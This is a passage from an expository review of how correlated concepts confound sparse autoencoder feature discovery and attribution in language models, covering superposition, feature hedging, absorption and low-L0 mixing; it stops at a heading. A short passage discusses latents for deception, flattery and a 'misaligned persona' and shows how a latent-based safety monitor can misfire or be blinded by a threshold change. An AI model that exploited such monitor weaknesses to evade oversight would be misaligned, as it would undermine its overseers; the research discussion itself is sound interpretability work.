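# Correlated Concepts as Confounders of Feature Discovery and Attribution in Neural Networks

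## Concepts, dictionary latents and the meaning of confounding

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal activity. In much of the work on language models, they split this activity into many simpler parts, give each part a name such as "hostility" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and then use particular parts to explain or change the model's behaviour. A weakness of this approach is that the concepts these parts are supposed to represent often occur together. Hostile posts are often political, and legal prose is nearly always formal. This makes the concepts hard to tell apart, both for a method that learns from examples and for a person who reads the examples afterwards.

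### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, often thousands long, called the activation vector. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the point as lying at different distances along thousands of directions, many of which correspond to properties of the input that help with prediction.

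Call such a property a concept: that the text is in French, say, or that the speaker is angry. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents concepts as directions, and that the distance along a direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as a sum, here in slightly different letters:

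$$h(x) \approx \sum_j c_j(x)\, w_j$$

For an input $x$, $h(x)$ is the activation vector, $c_j(x)$ is the strength of concept $j$, and $w_j$ is that concept's direction. Under this view, the activation vector for a hostile political post contains some amount of the hostility direction, some amount of the politics direction, and contributions from the post's other concepts.

It is unclear how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the term's current popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) and distinguish a strong version from a weak one. The strong version covers every concept that a network uses, and it has known counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers only some concepts, which makes it hard to refute. Dictionary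 methods can work if only the weak version is true, but the concept under study must be one that it covers, and evidence that one concept has a direction does not show that another does.

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than $m$ concepts by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others. The interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once.

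Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, $h = c_1 - c_2$. A positive $h$ means that $c_1$ is present, and a negative $h$ means that $c_2$ is. This reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, as it is when both are absent. Such errors are rare if the concepts seldom occur together, but correlation makes them more common. If each concept appears in 1% of inputs, both appear in one input in ten thousand when they are independent, and in one in two hundred when half the inputs with one concept also contain the other.

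Superposition would also help to explain why single neurons make poor units of explanation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. (Overlap is not the only possible cause. As Shi and colleagues point out, directions at perfect right angles to one another would also give mixed neurons if they did not line up with the neurons' own axes.)

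### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to work backwards from many activations to the stock. This is dictionary learning, and the usual tool for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$:

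$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero, and after training most entries are zero on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few entries that remain:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

Each $i$ is one latent. The number $z_i$ is its activation on this token, and the vector $d_i$ is its direction, which stays the same for all tokens. Training looks for weights that make the following loss small on average:

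$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises every active latent in proportion to its activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ because training could otherwise reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this loss on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

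A dictionary's width, $n$, is the number of latents in it, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million, each with an L0 below 300. Researchers choose the width before training, so a dictionary with 34 million latents is not evidence that the model has 34 million concepts.

The loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction of the activations, without reference to concepts or to what the model does with the activations afterwards. Researchers hope that the description with the lowest loss is also the true one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats recovery of the underlying structure as a separate goal that needs its own evidence. The two goals can conflict when concepts are correlated. For example,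 if one latent for "hostile political text" reconstructs the activations at a lower loss than a hostility latent and a politics latent together, training favours the single latent.

### Why a latent is not a concept

The literature often uses "feature" for both the thing in the network and the unit in the dictionary, which hides the question of whether they match. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) keeps "feature" for the ground-truth concept and "latent" for the learned direction that may encode it. Researchers assume that the network represents the concept, whereas they can measure the latent's direction and activation. Whether a latent matches any single concept is an empirical question, and it may not have a definite answer. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are really composed of such units or whether the units are only a convenient description.

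Training produces latents as numbered entries without names. Typically a person or another language model then reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a short description of what they share. Lamsiyah and colleagues call that description a hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues ask that the concept be reliably present when the latent is active, and that changing the latent change the model's behaviour to match. They had more difficulty measuring whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. When concepts co-occur, a handful of top examples is weak evidence for any of these claims. If the twenty strongest examples are all both hostile and political, even careful reading won't reveal which property the latent follows.

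To find out what a latent does, researchers intervene on it or estimate what an intervention would do. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation vector, giving $h + \varepsilon d_i$. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, giving $h - z_i d_i$. Gradient attribution estimates the latent's effect on an output $F$ as $z_i\, d_i^{\top} \nabla F(h)$. It needs only one backward pass for all latents, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. However, it assumes that $F$ is linear near the current activation, which it may not be.

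### Confounding

A confounder is a common cause of two quantities that makes them correlate even though neither affects the other. Wesleyan University's teaching slides *Confounding* (2021) give the example of ice cream sales and drownings. More people drown on days when shops sell more ice cream, and a regression in the slides estimates about 0.53 more drownings for each extra thousand dollars of sales. The confounder is hot weather, which leads people both to buy ice cream and to go to the beach.

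The regression works as a description, since someone who knew only the day's ice cream sales could use them to guess the number of drownings. But it cannot be used to predict what would happen if the town banned ice cream. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025) insist on keeping descriptive and causal questions apart in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers. A randomised trial can answer the causal question because chance decides who gets the treatment, so no background factor can drive both the treatment and the result. Where a trial is impossible, researchers have to measure the confounder, or find a stand-in for it, and adjust for it. Geneticists have long had to do this for ancestry, which can make a harmless gene variant look like a cause of disease.

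Steering and ablation resemble a clinical trial because the researcher sets how active the latent is, rather than letting it depend on the text. This is an advantage over medicine, where researchers can't set a patient's history. But it protects against only one of at least three kinds of mistake that correlated concepts cause.

### Three errors with one latent

Suppose a dictionary trained largely on text from online forums contains a latent labelled "hostility". On these forums, political arguments turn hostile far more often than gardening advice does. Suppose also that the model sometimes insults its users, and a developer wants to know why and make it stop.

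The dictionary may have learned a direction that mixes two concepts. Let $w_H$ and $w_P$ be the model's own directions for hostility and political argument, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let the latent's direction be $d = 0.8\,w_H + 0.6\,w_P$. If the encoder reads along this same direction, an angry note about a parking space scores 0.8, a calm post about tax policy scores 0.6, and a furious post about tax policy scores 1.4. The strongest examples are then all furious posts about politics, and the label "hostility" looks well supported. Steering against the latent would remove political content from the activation along with the hostility. Directions estimated without a dictionary have the same weakness. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that other factors that co-occur in the examples can contaminate the direction. One known cause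 of such mixing in SAEs is feature hedging, in which the dictionary has too few latents to give each concept its own.

Even if the dictionary is faultless and has a latent that tracks only hostility, the developer can still select that latent for the wrong reason. Suppose that, over several thousand prompts, the latent is more active before insulting replies than before polite ones, so the developer ranks it as the top suspect. Suppose also that political argument in the prompt triggers the insults, whether or not anyone is angry, and that it makes prompts angrier. Political argument is then a confounder: it raises both the latent's activation and the rate of insults, so the two correlate even though neither influences the other. The correlation would disappear if the developer compared political prompts only with other political prompts, and ablating the latent would not change the rate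 of insults. If the latent did turn out to have some effect, the developer would have picked well by luck, since the correlation did not measure that effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe the general problem: "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional."

Suppose instead that the developer does run the ablation, and the insults stop. The effect is real, but the developer may still attribute it to the wrong concept. Perhaps the latent cleanly tracks political argument, and was named "hostility" only because the texts someone read to name it were heated. The developer reports that hostility in the prompt makes the model insulting, and retrains the model to stay patient with angry users, but the model still insults users in calm conversations about tax policy. The concept behind the effect could also be simpler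 than politics. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a latent that correlates with a high-level behaviour may capture only a simple linguistic cue that accompanies it, such as a stock phrase, and recommends paraphrasing the examples that activate the latent most strongly to check whether it still activates.

These mistakes need different repairs. A better dictionary would fix the mixed direction but not a careless choice among its latents. An ablation can reveal that a latent has no effect, but it cannot show whether the latent represents hostility or politics, because it acts on a direction regardless of its label. To distinguish the two, the developer needs texts that contain one without the other, such as the angry note about parking and the calm post about taxes. Shi and colleagues make a related point when they grade claims about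 a network's concepts on six levels. Recovering a concept's direction and showing that an intervention changes behaviour through the claimed pathway are separate levels, and success at one does not establish the other. The mistakes can also occur together. When a mixed latent has a real effect, the ablation does not show which of its concepts produced that effect.

This mixing matters because people hope to use latents to make models safer. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents related to deception, flattery, biased language and dangerous instructions. They proposed using such latents to detect unwanted behaviour or steer the model away from it, but cautioned that they had not shown any of them to be useful for safety. Later work traces broadly harmful conduct to latents for a "misaligned persona". A monitor built on the mixed latent above, with a threshold of 0.5, would flag every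 calm question about tax policy. If the operators raised the threshold to 1 to prevent this, the monitor would miss the angry note about the parking space.

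## Why concepts co-occur and how networks store them

Hostility and political argument occur together on forums because the same discussions give rise to both. Dogs and animals occur together because every dog is an animal. A correlation coefficient cannot distinguish these cases, but they need different treatment. Comparing texts on the same topic can remove a correlation that the topic produced, but no choice of texts can include a dog without including an animal.

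### Where the correlations come from

A hidden factor such as topic, register or speaker can make many concepts appear together. Court reports contain formal wording, dates, Latin phrases and sums of money, but none of these causes the others. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped the latents in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, by how often they fired in the same stretch of text. With two groups, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group mainly split into short messages and dialogue on one side and long scientific papers on the other, which differ in register as much as in topic.

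In a hierarchy, a concept can depend completely on a broader one and still correlate only modestly with it. Suppose 10% of passages mention an animal and 1% mention a dog. Every passage with a dog also has an animal, but the correlation is only 0.30 because most passages with an animal have no dog. A researcher can therefore find passages with an animal but no dog, but not the reverse.

Mutually exclusive concepts are negatively correlated, since one animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. If two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens and never on the same one, their correlation is only −0.11, which is easy to overlook. Finally, grammar and templates affect where concepts occur relative to each other. In an English possessive, an apostrophe comes right after a noun, and in a web address, the domain name comes before the path. These patterns occur in texts on any topic, so controlling for topic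 does not remove them.

### From two topics to a factor model

The effect of a hidden factor is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose a collection of texts covers two topics equally often. Concepts A and B each fire in 80% of texts on one topic and in 20% of texts on the other, and within each topic they fire independently. Over the whole collection each fires half the time, so if they were independent overall they would fire together in 25% of texts. In fact they do so in 34%:

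$$P(A \text{ and } B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.34$$

Dividing the excess of 0.09 by each concept's variance of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.36. Seeing A in a text raises the probability of B from 50% to 68%, but A provides no information about B if the topic is already known. A concept with the opposite pattern, appearing in 20% of texts on the first topic and 80% on the second, would have a correlation of −0.36 with both A and B.

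Each concept correlates with the topic at 0.6, and multiplying the two concepts' correlations gives the same figure, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a hundred such concepts, the hundred correlations with the topic would therefore account for all 4,950 pairwise correlations.

A factor model extends this to several hidden factors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use one to generate artificial activations whose true concepts they know, so that they can test how well SAEs recover them. For each sample, the model first draws a score for every concept:

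$$g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta} \odot \eta$$

Here $\epsilon$ holds a few random factors that all concepts share, $\eta$ holds separate noise for each concept, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Row $i$ of the matrix $F$ sets how strongly concept $i$ follows each factor. The scores then have the correlation matrix

$$\Sigma = FF^{\top} + \mathrm{diag}(\delta), \qquad \delta_i = 1 - \sum_j F_{ij}^2$$

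Concept $i$ fires when its score exceeds the threshold $\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It therefore fires with probability $p_i$, whatever its correlations with other concepts. Statisticians call this a Gaussian copula, in which the dependence between concepts comes from a joint normal distribution and the thresholds separately set how often each concept fires.

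In the two-topic example, the thresholds would be 0. The scores would need a correlation of about 0.54 to produce a firing correlation of 0.36, because reducing each score to "fires" or "does not fire" weakens the correlation. The standard benchmark has 16,384 concepts and 25 factors, so $F$ needs about 410,000 entries, while a full list of pairwise correlations would need 134 million. Shared ancestry creates the same kind of structure in genetics.

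In this model, normal scores that aren't perfectly correlated always leave some chance that "dog" is active without "animal", so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso enforce hierarchy in a separate step that turns off a specific concept whenever its general one is off. In another step, they keep one concept at random when mutually exclusive concepts would be active together. They also say they do not know how strong the correlations in real language models are. At their default setting, a typical pair of scores has a correlation of only about 0.05, positive or negative.

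### Co-occurrence, co-activation and similar directions

The 0.36 figure describes concepts in a collection of texts, and it depends on what counts as occurring together. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same article but never in the same token.

The correlation between two latents' activations depends on both the dictionary and the text. If training merges concepts A and B into one latent, there are no separate latents to correlate, even though the concepts co-occur in the text just as often.

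Researchers usually measure the similarity of two concepts' directions as the cosine of the angle between them, which they can compute from the weights without running any text. This similarity need not match how often the concepts co-occur. In SynthSAEBench, for instance, the directions are random and unrelated to which concepts fire together.

In real models, latents that fire together also tend, to some extent, to have similar directions. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and counted how often latents fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then clustered the latents separately by these counts and by the cosines between their directions. The two clusterings agreed 954 standard deviations more closely than expected from shuffled labels. With thousands of latents, even a weak link can produce a figure this large, so the result is strong evidence that a link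 exists but doesn't reveal much about any given pair.

### What training does with correlated concepts

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used very small networks to study how networks store concepts. Each network had to compress a list of artificial concepts into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list through a ReLU. In a correlated set, all the concepts were present or absent together, though each had its own random strength. In an anticorrelated set, at most one concept was present at a time.

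Training gave correlated concepts orthogonal directions when the network had enough dimensions. When three correlated pairs had to share two dimensions, the two concepts in each pair usually ended up side by side. Anticorrelated concepts got opposite directions, which lets a ReLU remove the interference between them. A larger network stored two sets of ten concepts in ten dimensions. Directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between the sets. If real networks do the same, their activations on texts of a single kind might show very little superposition.

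As the pairs became more frequent, some of them collapsed. For a collapsed pair whose concepts have strengths $a$ and $b$, the network keeps only the principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and drops the difference, $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, so no dictionary trained on the activations could recover the difference. No pair collapsed while each pair was present on fewer than about 5% of inputs, and all three had collapsed by the time each was present on about 25%.

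Those concepts came in tidy artificial pairs. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, gave a similar network the correlations of real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a large sample of Wikipedia, leaving out common ones such as prepositions. Each of about 1.6 million training samples recorded which of these words appeared somewhere in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and ignored their order. The network compressed this list to $m$ dimensions and rebuilt it. Its output for word $i$ is

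$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is its direction. The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is the interference from all the other words present.

This interference can be useful because words are correlated. If they occurred independently, it would be noise, and the network would need a negative bias $b_i$ to suppress it. "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so if their directions overlap, "December" pushes the output for "Christmas" towards its correct value of 1 when both words are present. "Christmas" on its own produces an output of only about 0.2. When all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months does not produce a false "Christmas".

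Words connected with the Beatles depend even more on their context. The network hardly reconstructs "Beatles" when given that word alone, but the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contain it. The negative bias is still useful because it keeps the output low when the words that usually accompany "Beatles" appear without it. However, it also weakens the output when "Beatles" appears with words that rarely accompany it.

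Sharing directions also keeps the weights small. Storing $d$ words at full strength takes a total squared weight of about $d$, while projecting them onto $m$ shared directions takes only $m$. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing, as does a narrow layer. Prieto and colleagues saw both effects in their experiments. With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back with weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months lay in a circle in calendar order, and a linear readout recovered them almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$) even though no two of their directions were at right angles.

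This was not true of most words. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for only the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. The network is also much simpler than a language model, although a small transformer trained to list the words in its input so far produced the same clusters and circle.

Even the words that the network reconstructed badly, with $R^2$ below 0.3, clustered with words of related meaning. The network placed a medical term near other medical terms without storing enough to tell it apart from them. Finding a concept's direction near those of related concepts is therefore poor evidence that the network represents that particular concept.

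Two words can have related directions even if they never appear together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) deleted every sentence that contained two months, then trained word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the words around it. At moderate embedding sizes, the months' vectors still formed a circle. The researchers attribute this to the time of year affecting many other words too, so each month's position can still be worked out from the other words that appear near it. Deleting the examples in which two concepts appear together may therefore leave the hidden factor's effect on their directions largely intact.

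Some of the geometry in a network's representations does not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network arranged the cities as a map because the task required their coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions in the representations that encoded these coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

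### Clusters of latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, but researchers can count how often latents fire together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this using dictionaries for Gemma-2-2b and GPT-2 Small. For each pair of latents, they compared the rate at which both fired on the same token with the product of their separate rates, which is the rate expected if they fired independently. Many pairs fired together less often than expected, and some more often.

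To find groups, they scored each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Concepts A and B above would score 0.34/0.66, or 0.52. They then cut the weaker links until no cluster had more than 200 latents.

One cluster of latents in Gemma-2-2b is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central latent fires on all of these phrases, and separate latents fire for "one of", "some of" and "all of". Intermediate phrases activate a mixture, with the "some of" latent stronger in "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger in "almost all of". Each latent in this cluster still makes sense by itself, and their combined meaning is predictable from the individual latents.

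In GPT-2 Small, seven latents correspond to the seven days of the week. An eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday in its strongest examples, but within this cluster it marks day tokens that have no space in front of them. Labelling it from its strongest examples alone would therefore give the wrong concept.

Clarke and colleagues also found latents that have similar directions but rarely fire together. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to find a direction for number words in Gemma-2-2b. The latent closest to that direction fires most strongly on "one", but it rarely fires alongside the latents for other numbers. They suspect this is due to feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs.

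Clusters became smaller and less common as the dictionaries grew wider, which suggests that some of them come from the dictionary rather than the language model. A small dictionary may have room only for "red" and "circle", so both must fire on a red circle. A larger one can give "red circle" its own latent. The examples also come from a manual search for clusters that made sense, and those in Gemma-2-2b were generally harder to interpret, so the examples show that such clusters can occur but not how common they are.

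### When a joint latent is correct

A joint latent for "red circle" may be accurate or mistaken, depending on how the network stores and uses "red" and "circle". If training has collapsed the two concepts into their principal component, the network has only the combination, and separate latents would describe a distinction that it lacks. If the network keeps two directions and its later layers respond differently to each, a joint latent hides a distinction that the network uses. The network may also store the concepts separately while its later layers treat them alike, in which case a joint latent reflects how the network uses the concepts but not how it stores them. Shi and colleagues accordingly count a merger as a failure only relative to the concepts that the researcher set out to recover.

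The activations may not be enough to determine which concepts those should be. A commenter on *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, a LessWrong post, considers two concepts that fire together with independent strengths. Their activations spread over a plane, and infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes span that plane. The experimenters chose one pair when they built the toy network, but the commenter argues that the SAE's training data contain no information about that choice. Inputs on which only one concept fires would help, because their activations lie along that concept's axis.

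Such inputs can also show that the network has confused the two concepts. Suppose a model trained on forums learns to treat any political question as an attack. A joint latent for hostile politics would then fire on a calm question about tax policy. The latent would accurately reflect the model, which responds to the question as if it were hostile, even though a monitor built on the latent would seem to have raised a false alarm.

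## Merged latents: one unit carrying several concepts

A joint latent is accurate if the network itself has fused the two concepts, but dictionaries also produce joint latents for concepts that the network keeps apart. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how this happens. If a concept that has a latent is correlated with one that has none, training mixes some of the second concept into the first one's latent. This makes the latent slightly wrong on most inputs but reduces the larger error on inputs that contain both concepts, which lowers the total squared error because squaring gives large errors more weight.

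### The best single latent for two concepts

The smallest case needs only two concepts and one latent. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "animal" and $f_2$ the direction for "dog", both of length 1 and at right angles. On 30% of inputs there is an animal but no dog, so the activation vector $h$ is $f_1$. On 10% there is a dog, so $h$ is $f_1 + f_2$. On the rest $h$ is zero. To keep the algebra short, let the latent have no bias, and let it be tied, meaning that its encoder and decoder use the same unit vector $v$. Its reconstruction of $h$ is then $(v^{\top}h)\,v$, with squared error

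$$\lVert h - (v^{\top}h)\,v \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - (v^{\top}h)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the latent. Training therefore has to make the average of $(v^{\top}h)^2$ as large as possible. That average equals $v^{\top}Mv$, where $M$ is the average of $hh^{\top}$. In coordinates along $f_1$ and $f_2$,

$$M = 0.3\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

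The unit vector that maximises $v^{\top}Mv$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, here about 0.43. It is

$$v \approx 0.96\,f_1 + 0.29\,f_2$$

so the best latent has a cosine of 0.96 with "animal" and 0.29 with "dog". A pure animal latent would have an average error of 0.10, all of it from the dogs it leaves out. The merged latent has an average error of 0.07. It makes a small error of 0.08 on each animal that isn't a dog, and in return its error on each dog falls from 1 to 0.45.

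This $v$ is also the first principal component of the activations, computed without subtracting their mean. Dictionary learning with a single latent is therefore principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest shared variation whether or not it belongs to one concept. The pure latent would be optimal only if the off-diagonal entry of $M$, the probability that both concepts are present, were zero. The latent mixes the concepts more when they occur together more often. If 30% of inputs had dogs and 10% had other animals, its cosines with the animal and dog directions would be 0.76 and 0.65.

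Even the milder mixture could mislead someone who labels latents from their strongest examples. The latent's activation is 1.25 on dogs and 0.96 on other animals, so its strongest examples are all dogs, although only a quarter of the animals are. That person would probably label the latent "dog", even though its direction is much closer to "animal".

### Four toy cases

Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on artificial 50-dimensional activations. These SAEs had biases, and their encoders and decoders could differ. The first concept was present on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second appeared with and without the first.

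| Relation between the concepts | Rate of $f_2$ when $f_1$ is present | Rate of $f_2$ when $f_1$ is absent | Correlation | What the latent learned | Effect of a strong sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | $f_1$ only | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | None |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | Removed the mixing |
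| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.11 | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ | None |

In the hierarchical case, the latent's cosine with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its cosine with $f_1$ in both the encoder and the decoder. The eigenvector calculation gives nearly the same ratio, 0.24, for these rates.

Without a decoder bias, a fixed vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, even independent concepts would merge, because they sometimes occur together by chance, which makes the off-diagonal entry of $M$ positive. In the independent case, training set the bias to 0.2 times $f_2$, the average amount of $f_2$ in the data. The remaining error along $f_2$ was then unrelated to whether $f_1$ was present, so the latent could not reduce it and did not pick up $f_2$.

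This also explains the negative component in the last row. If the bias supplies the usual amount of $f_2$, that is too much when $f_1$ is present, and the latent can subtract the excess. With a bias, mixing therefore depends on correlation between the concepts, not just co-occurrence.

A sparsity penalty helped only with the plain positive correlation. In that case, a latent that contains some $f_2$ also responds when $f_2$ appears alone, and the penalty discourages this extra activity. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixing, though Chanin and colleagues expect this to work only when the correlation is weak. In a hierarchy, $f_2$ never appears alone, so there is no extra activity to penalize. A negative component makes the latent less active, if anything.

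With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both concepts exactly in the positive and negative cases, even with the weak penalty. Correlation alone therefore did not cause the mixing, which also required a shortage of latents. For hierarchical concepts, adding a second latent tends to replace hedging with feature absorption, in which the second latent fires in place of the general one.

### Measuring hedging in language models

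Chanin and colleagues argue that hedging is likely the norm in language models, because even very wide dictionaries seem to miss some concepts and nearly every concept is probably correlated with others. They had no true directions to compare against, so they looked for a side effect of hedging. If a latent contains part of a concept that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that concept and training further should remove that part from the old latent.

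They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also gave an unextended copy the same further training, so that any difference between the two came from the new latents. For each old latent $i$, let $\delta_i$ be its decoder direction in the extended SAE minus its direction in the copy. The hedging degree is

$$h_{\mathrm{deg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\mathrm{new}})\rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\mathrm{rand}})\rVert\Big)$$

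where $L$ is the number of old latents. The first term is the part of the change that lies in the space spanned by the new latents' directions. The second is the part that lies in the space of 64 random directions, which in Gemma-2-2b, with its 2,304 dimensions, would be about a sixth of the change's length by chance alone. A positive value means that the old latents moved along the new directions more than chance would predict. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption should change a general latent's encoder and leave its decoder alone.

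The hedging degree was measured in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2b and on Llama-3.2-1b, a small open model from Meta. It was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but never reached zero. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty had less hedging than BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs. That fits the toy result for positive correlations. The choice of layer made little difference. Very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than narrowness did.

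Some of the fall with width could come from the measure itself. Adding 64 latents makes a dictionary of 128 latents 50% larger, but it makes one of 65,536 only about 0.1% larger. If each new latent draws on only a few old ones, the average over all old latents will fall with width even when those few are as badly mixed as before. The value also depends on how many latents the researchers add. At a width of 8,192, it kept rising until they had added about 250. The measure is therefore decent evidence that some hedging remains in wide dictionaries, but it doesn't give the size of the foreign component in a typical latent.

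Chanin and colleagues added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192 for Gemma-2-2b, and the new latent fired on links to CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute found mainly in such links. Since "rel" can also link other things, the latent for a general concept seems to have been carrying part of a more specific one. However, this was the largest of 8,192 changes, and the labels come from reading the top examples for each latent.

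### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every concept can still merge concepts if it can use only a few latents at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) began with five artificial concepts, each present on 40% of inputs. An average of two concepts were therefore present per input, which they call the true L0. One concept was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

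An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. Another SAE started at the correct solution but moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four other concepts each picked up a positive component of the shared concept and no component of one another. When the correlations were negative, the components were negative too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the negative case matters most in practice because most pairs of concepts in language are unrelated. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of "Harry Potter".

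They also proved that the correct dictionary is unstable when L0 is too low. Suppose every latent matches one concept exactly, and the SAE keeps only the $K$ largest activations on each input. On some inputs it will keep latent $i$ and cut latent $j$, although concept $j$ is present. Now tilt latent $i$ slightly towards concept $j$:

$$d_i = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

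If the two concepts have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$ on such an input, the error in the plane of $f_i$ and $f_j$ becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this has slope $-2m_im_j$, so a small tilt lowers the error. On all other inputs the tilt raises the error only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for small $\varepsilon$. The average error therefore falls as soon as the latent starts to tilt. This means the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, and training can move the SAE away from it even if it starts there.

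The proof covers only SAEs without biases, and for these it predicts a positive tilt whenever two concepts occur together, whatever their correlation. In the experiments, however, the latents for the four uncorrelated concepts did not mix, even though those concepts must often have occurred together, and negative correlations gave negative components. The decoder bias is probably the reason, as in the one-latent case. It can supply the average amount of what the latents leave out, so only the correlated part is worth mixing in.

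A larger experiment used 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE recovered every concept when its L0 was also 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and the latents for the most frequent concepts were the worst. Setting L0 too high did less harm, and many latents were still correct at 18. The harm from a low L0 was also hard to undo. Many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and was gradually raised to 11 during training, whereas an SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the right concepts.

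### Why reconstruction is a poor guide

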